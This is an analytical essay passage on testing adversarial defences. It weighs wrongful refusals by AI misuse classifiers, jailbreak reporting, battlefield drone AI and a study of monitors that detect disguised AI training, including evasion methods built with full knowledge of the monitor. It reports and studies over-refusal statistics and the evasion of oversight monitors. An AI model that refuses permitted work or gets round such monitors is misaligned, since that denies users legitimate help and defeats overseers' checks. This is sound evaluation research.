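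*Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards*, Improve the News' summary of opinions about the launch, gives the nearest figure, reporting that more than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions ran at full capability. The remainder includes both rightful and wrongful blocks, so wrongful refusals affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but they could still be common for some users. If security professionals accounted for a tenth of all sessions and nearly all the blocks, they could encounter a block in almost half of their sessions.

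Research studies give more exact numbers, but for smaller models:

| Study | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tava | Additional refusals among 56 harmless prompts | – | at most 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tasks completed with no attack | 77.9% | 80.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, PIGuard filter on AgentDyn | Tasks completed with no attack | 46.7% | 20.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, ProtectAI filter on AgentDyn | Tasks completed with no attack | 46.7% | 0.0% |

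Task completion is an indirect measure of refusal, since an agent can fail for other reasons. Tava's test is direct but small. If an update made the defender refuse 3 percent of such prompts, a sample of 56 would still have about an even chance of showing at most one refusal. The prompts were also general instructions, and wrongful refusals are more likely among requests that resemble harmful ones.

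Users can report only the refusals they notice. Days after the launch, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was changing course after being criticized for quietly downgrading certain requests made to Fable 5. Under the arrangement Anthropic described at the end of June, when a classifier blocks a request, users get a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Users who find that answer adequate may still not complain.

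Developers can investigate false alarms more easily than payment companies can. If they log blocked requests, reviewers can read a random sample without letting any through. But blocking a request still prevents anyone from learning what the user would have done with the answer. A question about a software flaw, for example, may come from a criminal or from the person whose job is to repair it.

Successful attacks are hard to find. The victim of a prompt injection may not notice it, and someone who uses a jailbreak to commit a crime has reason to keep it secret. Anthropic invites researchers to submit jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, but people submit only the methods they are willing to disclose. Anthropic and other companies are also drafting a scale that rates each reported jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it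 works for, and how easy it is to use and obtain. The scale would help developers address the most dangerous reported jailbreaks first, but they can't rate attacks they don't know about.

### Learning from real attackers or waiting

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to improve the safeguards while people were using the model. Its representative, Penn, told Nolan (2026) that the classifiers might block some harmless requests at first, but the company wanted to make the model available safely as soon as it could. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected these errors to decline as testing continued after launch.

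The best reason to learn from deployment is that real users and attackers are more varied than those in tests. Tava's attackers converged on a few patterns, and Zhang and colleagues' defender did much worse against an attacker it had not trained against. Only ordinary use shows which harmless requests people make, so a developer that delays deployment also delays finding out which users its filter wrongly blocks.

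By November 2026 Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models pending improvements to its misuse filters, as its head, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the aim is to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with development. Amodei argues for slowing AI development enough to handle the risks, but he considers stopping it neither feasible nor desirable.

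The argument for waiting to deploy a model is that the failures its developer learns from might harm other people. A spam filter that misses a new trick lets through some unwanted mail before the next update. A model that can find and exploit software flaws could help someone break into a hospital's computers, and withdrawing the model afterwards would not undo the damage. Repeated attempts increase the danger, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Learning in deployment is therefore easier to justify when single failures are small and reversible, and when the developer is likely to notice them.

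The pause covers only new models, so Anthropic can still learn from attacks on those it has already released. It could run a new filter on traffic to those models without blocking anything, and have people review a random sample of what the filter would have stopped. But attackers may behave differently once a more capable model gives them more to gain. Releasing a model only to vetted organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 (a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards), would show how filters affect legitimate security work but would attract few of the people the filters are meant to stop.

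The pause also needs a test for when it should end. WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) describes the condition for ending it as better internal systems to flag harmful use. A filter can flag more harmful use by flagging more of everything, so the test should include unfamiliar attacks and a limit on wrongful refusals.

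## Whether surviving a live opponent shows that a system is good

Anthropic wants better filters in place before it releases its next model to the public, which includes attackers. Arms makers tend to treat contact with real attackers as the best test, and they advertise products as "combat-proven" or "battle-tested". *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (Hunder, 2026) quotes Danylo Tsvok, head of the AI centre at Ukraine's defence ministry, making this argument: "This is the place where you can understand whether your system works."

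The argument needs four premises:

1. Real opponents probe a system harder than testers do.
2. The recorded results cover what matters.
3. Success so far predicts success later.
4. Success here carries over to other opponents and places.

A foreign buyer needs all four, but an army that will keep fighting the same enemy in the same place can do without the last one.

### Whether real opponents probe harder

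Real opponents have more at stake than hired testers, and no test plan limits what they may try. The Excalibur shell passed a trial that included jamming, then failed against Russian jammers that improved over months. Laboratory tests are even less demanding than such trials. In a four-day event in Alaska in June 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, had five companies test drones and radios against simulated jammers. Most of these systems had never flown outside a laboratory (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*). At first the systems struggled to follow their routes and keep track of targets, partly because of the jamming and partly because the technology was less mature than expected. Several companies made progress before the event ended.

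The unit wanted companies to have such trials "all the time", with soldiers taking part. It started Project G.I., a prize competition in which companies demonstrate drones to military operators. It also started a task force, the Range Strike Group, to find out why so few companies can get onto a test range. One reason is that jamming is hard to arrange legally, because anyone who disrupts GPS or radio signals for a test in the United States has to satisfy the Pentagon, the aviation regulator and the communications regulator.

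However, an opponent probes only as hard as it needs to and may be saving its best methods for later, as armies do with reserve modes. A hired tester has no reason to hold back and can start with a full description of the system, which few opponents obtain. Field use still exposes a system to attacks that its designers did not imagine, so the premise is more reliable for the variety of attacks than for their strength.

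### Whether the record covers what matters

A hit in combat is harder to dispute than a laboratory score because it is clear whether the tank burned. Soldiers whose lives depend on a drone will also stop ordering one that fails.

Published figures often count a system's hits but leave out its false alarms and misses. Ukraine trains AI on battlefield images to recognise military objects in drone video. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that, according to the defence ministry, these systems analyse more than 100,000 video feeds a month and help identify about 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. That figure resembles a catch rate, but it doesn't show how often the software marks a tractor as an armoured vehicle, and it can't include targets that neither the software nor a person noticed.

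A random review of drone footage, like the one that could check the points scheme, would fill much of this gap if reviewers also counted the civilian objects that the software marked as military. Someone would have to decide to collect that count, because fighting a real enemy does not produce it.

### Whether success lasts

A system's long survival is evidence that it will keep surviving only if some systems are harder to defeat than others. Suppose half of all new systems are fragile and last 6 weeks on average, half are durable and last 26, and the chance of defeat in any week doesn't depend on a system's age. The average across all new systems is then 16 weeks. After 12 weeks, 14 percent of the fragile systems and 63 percent of the durable ones still work, so 82 percent of the survivors are durable. The survivors will last another 22 weeks on average. If every system had the same chance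 of defeat, survivors would last no longer from that point on than new systems would.

A good short record can also be luck. If 100 companies make drones that hit half their targets in the long run, and each advertises its first ten flights, about five will report eight hits or more.

The calculation about survivors also assumes that the enemy pays no extra attention to a system that does well, although enemies most want to defeat the weapons that succeed against them. Ukraine's interceptor drones had worked well against Russia's propeller-driven Shaheds. The fastest interceptors typically reach 300 to 400 kilometres an hour, according to ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026). That was fast enough until Russia began sending many jet-powered drones, which fly faster and much higher. In October 2026, manufacturers said it could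 take up to six months to build enough new interceptors and train their pilots. The old interceptors' success had not revealed this problem, because they had never needed their top speed to catch slow targets.

Ukraine's defences then recovered faster than the manufacturers' estimate suggested. By late October they were stopping nearly 60 percent of Geran-4 jet drones, and up to 80 percent in some attacks, according to *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia’s Geran-4 jet drones, General Staff says* (Murdoch, 2026). *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that in one week a month later, they shot down 77 percent of jet drones and neutralised 91 percent of other drones. The October and November figures may cover different models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

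The jets remained the larger problem. By Vivdych's count, 255 jets and roughly 70 other drones escaped that week, which implies Russia launched about 1,100 jets and 780 others. If Ukraine had stopped the jets at the same rate as the others, about 170 drones would have escaped instead of 325.

Supporters of the "combat-proven" label could say that this recovery is the real selling point, because a country at war learns to adapt. This is a good reply, but it means a buyer should ask for a list of past failures and how long each took to repair, which would be much better evidence of adaptability than a hit rate. The recovery also took a whole defence system, including F-16 and Mirage fighters and mobile gun crews, and a customer who buys only the interceptors doesn't get the rest.

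### Whether success carries over to other places

Other countries now train their own systems on Ukraine's battlefield data, so the data are a good test of how far success in one war carries over to another. The Brave1 Dataroom, which Ukraine launched in January 2026, is a secure environment where Ukrainian defence companies can train and validate algorithms. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reports that the American software company Palantir helped build it. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, it includes visual and thermal images of aerial targets, recorded in different weather, at different times of day and with different sensors. The ministry claims that such data significantly improve target recognition accuracy and shorten response times, but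 gives no figures for either.

On 12 March 2026 Fedorov, then defence minister, announced that allied countries could also train models on Ukrainian data but could not take the videos away. A separate platform, Avengers Labs, holds more than 5 million labelled frames. Britain was the first foreign government to gain access to it, and in September it invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). To protect its soldiers, Ukraine anonymises the data and releases them after a delay, so the tactics that foreign models learn from may already be out of date.

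*Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) makes a strong case for the data's value elsewhere, arguing that no peacetime exercise or simulation can reproduce the complexity of a live battlefield on this scale. American and Israeli combat data come largely from overhead surveillance and operations against weaker enemies, so they are a poor substitute for a record of war between two large armies.

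Battlefield data can lose value as conflicts change, even within a single war. According to CEPA, an American research institute, Russian crews fit their vehicles with cages and improvised armour, and an AI system trained on older images may no longer recognise a tank. It could have even more trouble with another country's vehicles. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, a Ukrainian developer says that spotting a Shahed at long range is a different problem from tracking a small drone at 200 metres, and that each situation needs its own training and evaluation. Several developers also complained about uneven data quality, and one considered good labels far more important than a good model.

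The footage may also include too little from the places where jamming was worst. Steckler and Winter-Levy say that many drone missions fail because of jamming and other countermeasures. A drone that loses its radio link may also stop sending video.

SkyFall, a Ukrainian drone maker, won the first phase of an American competition in March 2026 by a significant margin. This is some direct evidence that its products can succeed outside Ukraine under another country's test conditions, but it doesn't show how they would perform in a war against a different enemy.

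Gulf states offer a closer comparison, because Iran and Russia both use Shahed-type drones, and a drone of the same design should be about as hard to hit over Abu Dhabi as over Kyiv. Ukraine has signed ten-year drone deals with Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and The Washington Institute's *Helping the Gulf and Ukraine Build Their Counter-Drone Partnership* bases its case for closer cooperation on this shared threat. But Intelligence Online's *Abu Dhabi s'offre l'exclusivité des intercepteurs ukrainiens de Shahed* (2026) reports that the first deliveries of SkyFall's interceptors to the Emirates ran into incomplete integration and a critical shortage of operators, without whom even a good interceptor is not much use.

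Claims about performance in other climates mostly lack public evidence. The Dataroom covers many kinds of Ukrainian weather, but public results from deserts are hard to find, and a thermal camera may detect targets less reliably when the ground is as warm as they are.

The same is true of other rules of engagement, which determine when soldiers may fire. Suppose a detector recognises 95 percent of hostile drones and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless aircraft. Over a battlefield where half of all unidentified aircraft are hostile drones, 99 percent of its alarms are correct. Over a peaceful city where one in 1,000 is hostile, only about 9 percent are. The detector's error rates are the same in both places, but in the city a rule that lets soldiers fire on every alarm would mainly endanger harmless aircraft.

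Ukraine's data may well be the best available, and a model trained on Ukrainian footage may well need less local data than one trained from nothing. These are reasons to start from Ukraine's data, but a buyer would still have to run local tests before relying on the results.

### Simulated opponents

A developer without a live opponent can simulate one. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, did so for filters against spam and fake product reviews. Their method is a game similar to Dalvi and colleagues'. The learner chooses the filter's weights w, and the simulated adversary then rewrites its messages X to get past the filter. The learner looks for the weights that solve

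min over w of max over X in S(w) of F(w, X),

where F is the learner's loss and S(w) is the set of rewrites that suit the adversary best. If several rewrites suit it equally well, the learner prepares for the one that does the filter the most harm.

An adversary with complete freedom may write nonsense. In one of Benfield and colleagues' examples, a sensible rewording of a phishing email gave the adversary a loss of 0.869, while a string of meaningless letters gave it 0.443. The lower loss means the letters were better at evading the filter, but no criminal would send them because they couldn't deceive anyone. The researchers therefore required each rewrite to stay above a minimum similarity to the original. On this measure, which has a maximum of 1, the sensible rewording scored 0.992 and the meaningless letters 0.735.

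They trained filters on the earliest 2,000 messages in each collection and tested them on messages from later years, after real spammers had had time to change their methods. To vary the adversary's freedom, they set minimum similarities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and ran each from 100 random starting points. The adversary with the most freedom, at 0.9, consistently produced the filter with the worst median performance, because it had prepared the filter for attacks that real spammers did not make. Giving the adversary control of more messages also had mixed effects, since an adversary with ten messages produced the best filter in some years and a worse one in others.

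Filters trained in this way did better than an ordinary filter in every later year. But the comparison overstates their advantage because it used the best settings for each year, which nobody could have known in advance.

Choosing how much freedom to give a simulated attacker also requires evidence about real opponents. Benfield and colleagues suggest measuring how similar real attacks are before and after an attacker modifies them, but admit that earlier versions of a spam email are rarely available. Simulation can make a small amount of data from real attacks much more useful, but it can't fully replace that data.

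### Holding out whole families of attack

A developer can also use known attacks to estimate how a system will cope with unknown ones. The developer groups the attacks into families, removes one whole family from the training data, and tests the system on that family. Removing single attacks at random is much less informative, because similar attacks remain in the training data.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, applied this method to a problem in AI regulation. Some proposals would limit the training of powerful AI models but leave people free to run existing ones. To enforce such a limit, a regulator would need to know whether a chip was training a model, even if its user tried to hide it. Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier that uses nine measurements taken from the chip once a second, including power, temperature and memory use,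 and has no access to the model or its data.

Over five rounds, they invented 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier to recognise them. For each family, they also trained a classifier on ordinary work and all the other families, then tested it on the family left out. The table shows the range of detection rates within each round.

| Round and new disguises | Previous classifier | After training on the same family | With the family held out |
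|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Varying how hard the chip works | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2. Using less memory, imitating other work | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3. Mixing training with ordinary use of a model | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4. Combined methods on one chip | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4. Spreading training over several chips | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5. Attacks designed with full knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

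The classifier detected 100 percent of disguises from familiar families in every round, so testing only on those would have hidden its weakness on unseen ones. It detected an average of 95.2 percent of unseen disguises by attackers without inside knowledge, but missed more than half of the hardest kind in the last round. It also wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of harmless samples.

The results are probably better than most defenders could hope for. Training a model takes about three times as much energy as using it on the same amount of text, and disguising the training can spread that energy out but can't remove it. Spammers face no comparable physical limit when they choose their words. Rahman and Tajdari also assume that nobody can tamper with the measurements, which would require special hardware. They invented both the disguises and the defences, so they already knew about any held-out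 family of disguises they tested the classifier on.

They also held out whole chip models. A classifier trained on eight varied chip models was at least 99 percent accurate on the ninth, while one trained on a single consumer model often fell below 50 percent on data-centre chips. Variety in training therefore mattered a great deal for transfer. Ukraine's data vary in weather and sensors, but nearly all come from a war against one army.

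### Fresh attackers, bystanders and fixed limits

Held-out families still consist of attacks that someone has already thought of. To look for others, an operator can hire a team that has never attacked the system and give it a fixed budget of time, money and attempts. The budget should be reported with the result, because most systems fail eventually. If each attempt independently has a 2 percent chance of success, a team with 50 attempts has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and a team with 500 is almost certain to. The study of influence detectors similarly froze each detector and gave new attackers 100 rounds to evade it. A different team should do each test, since returning testers may repeat tricks that the developers have learned to expect.

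Surviving a live opponent does not show how much a system harms bystanders. To measure that, an operator has to take a random sample of the people or cases the system affects, including people who never complained, and find out what happened to them. A payment company can let through a random sample of the payments its system would have blocked and see how many were legitimate. Nobody can undo a drone strike to make the same check, so reviewers have to rely on recordings and inquiries on the ground. The sample must also be large enough to rule out a high error rate. If reviewers find no errors in 30 harmless cases, the true error rate could still be as high as almost 10 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, compared with 1 percent if they find none in 300.

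The next fast update could make all these results outdated. An operator can guard against this with limits that no update may breach, such as a maximum false-alarm rate or a minimum catch rate on old attacks. Unlike a penalty in the score, a limit can't be outweighed by a higher catch rate. It should be a fixed number, because a limit relative to the previous version allows slow decline. If each update may raise false alarms by 10%, ten updates can multiply them by about 2.6.

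Soldiers could reasonably object that such checks delay fixes. In the earlier model, in which a fix works for six weeks, taking eight days instead of seven to field it would lower coverage from 86 to 84 percent. A one-day check is therefore practical, though a six-month trial is not. In an emergency, the operator could release an update at once and withdraw it automatically if it had not passed the check within, say, two weeks.

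### A scorecard for two systems

The scorecard below gives invented results for two systems that detect hostile drones over a city. The systems have equal field records, both from a period when the enemy tried nothing new.

| Test | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Field record: hostile drones detected | 90% | 90% |
| Held-out families: average detected | 85% | 60% |
| Held-out families: worst result | 70% | 20% |
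| Fresh team with ten days: drones that escaped detection | 25% | 50% |
| Random sample of harmless flights: wrongly flagged | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Time to field an update | 3 weeks | 1 week |
| Updates last year that breached a limit | 0 of 12 | 5 of 40 |

If the city has 1,000 harmless flights a day, B would raise 15 false alarms a day and A only 2. A buyer who saw only the field record would miss this difference and might choose B for its faster updates.

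B's faster updates also help less than they seem to. Suppose the enemy introduces a new kind of attack every nine weeks, and each system detects it at its held-out average rate until an update restores the rate to 90 percent. A then spends three weeks at 85 percent and six at 90, for an average of 88.3 percent. B spends one week at 60 percent and eight at 90, for an average of 86.7 percent. A could take six weeks over each update and still match B, because a new attack lowers A's detection rate by only 5 points, compared with 30 for B.

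If the enemy always finds the worst family, A averages 83.3 percent and B 82.2, so B's quick repairs almost make up for its much deeper failures. But B's failures would be concentrated in single weeks, when four out of five attacking drones would escape detection. A city that could survive a small, steady number of attacks but not one disastrous week should still prefer A.

Combining the rows into one score would be a mistake, because vendors would work on whichever row was easiest to improve, and a high catch rate could hide a breach of the false-alarm limit. The tester should keep the limits as pass or fail and show the other results side by side. The tester should also keep the held-out families secret and replace them after each use, since a vendor who knows them can train on them.
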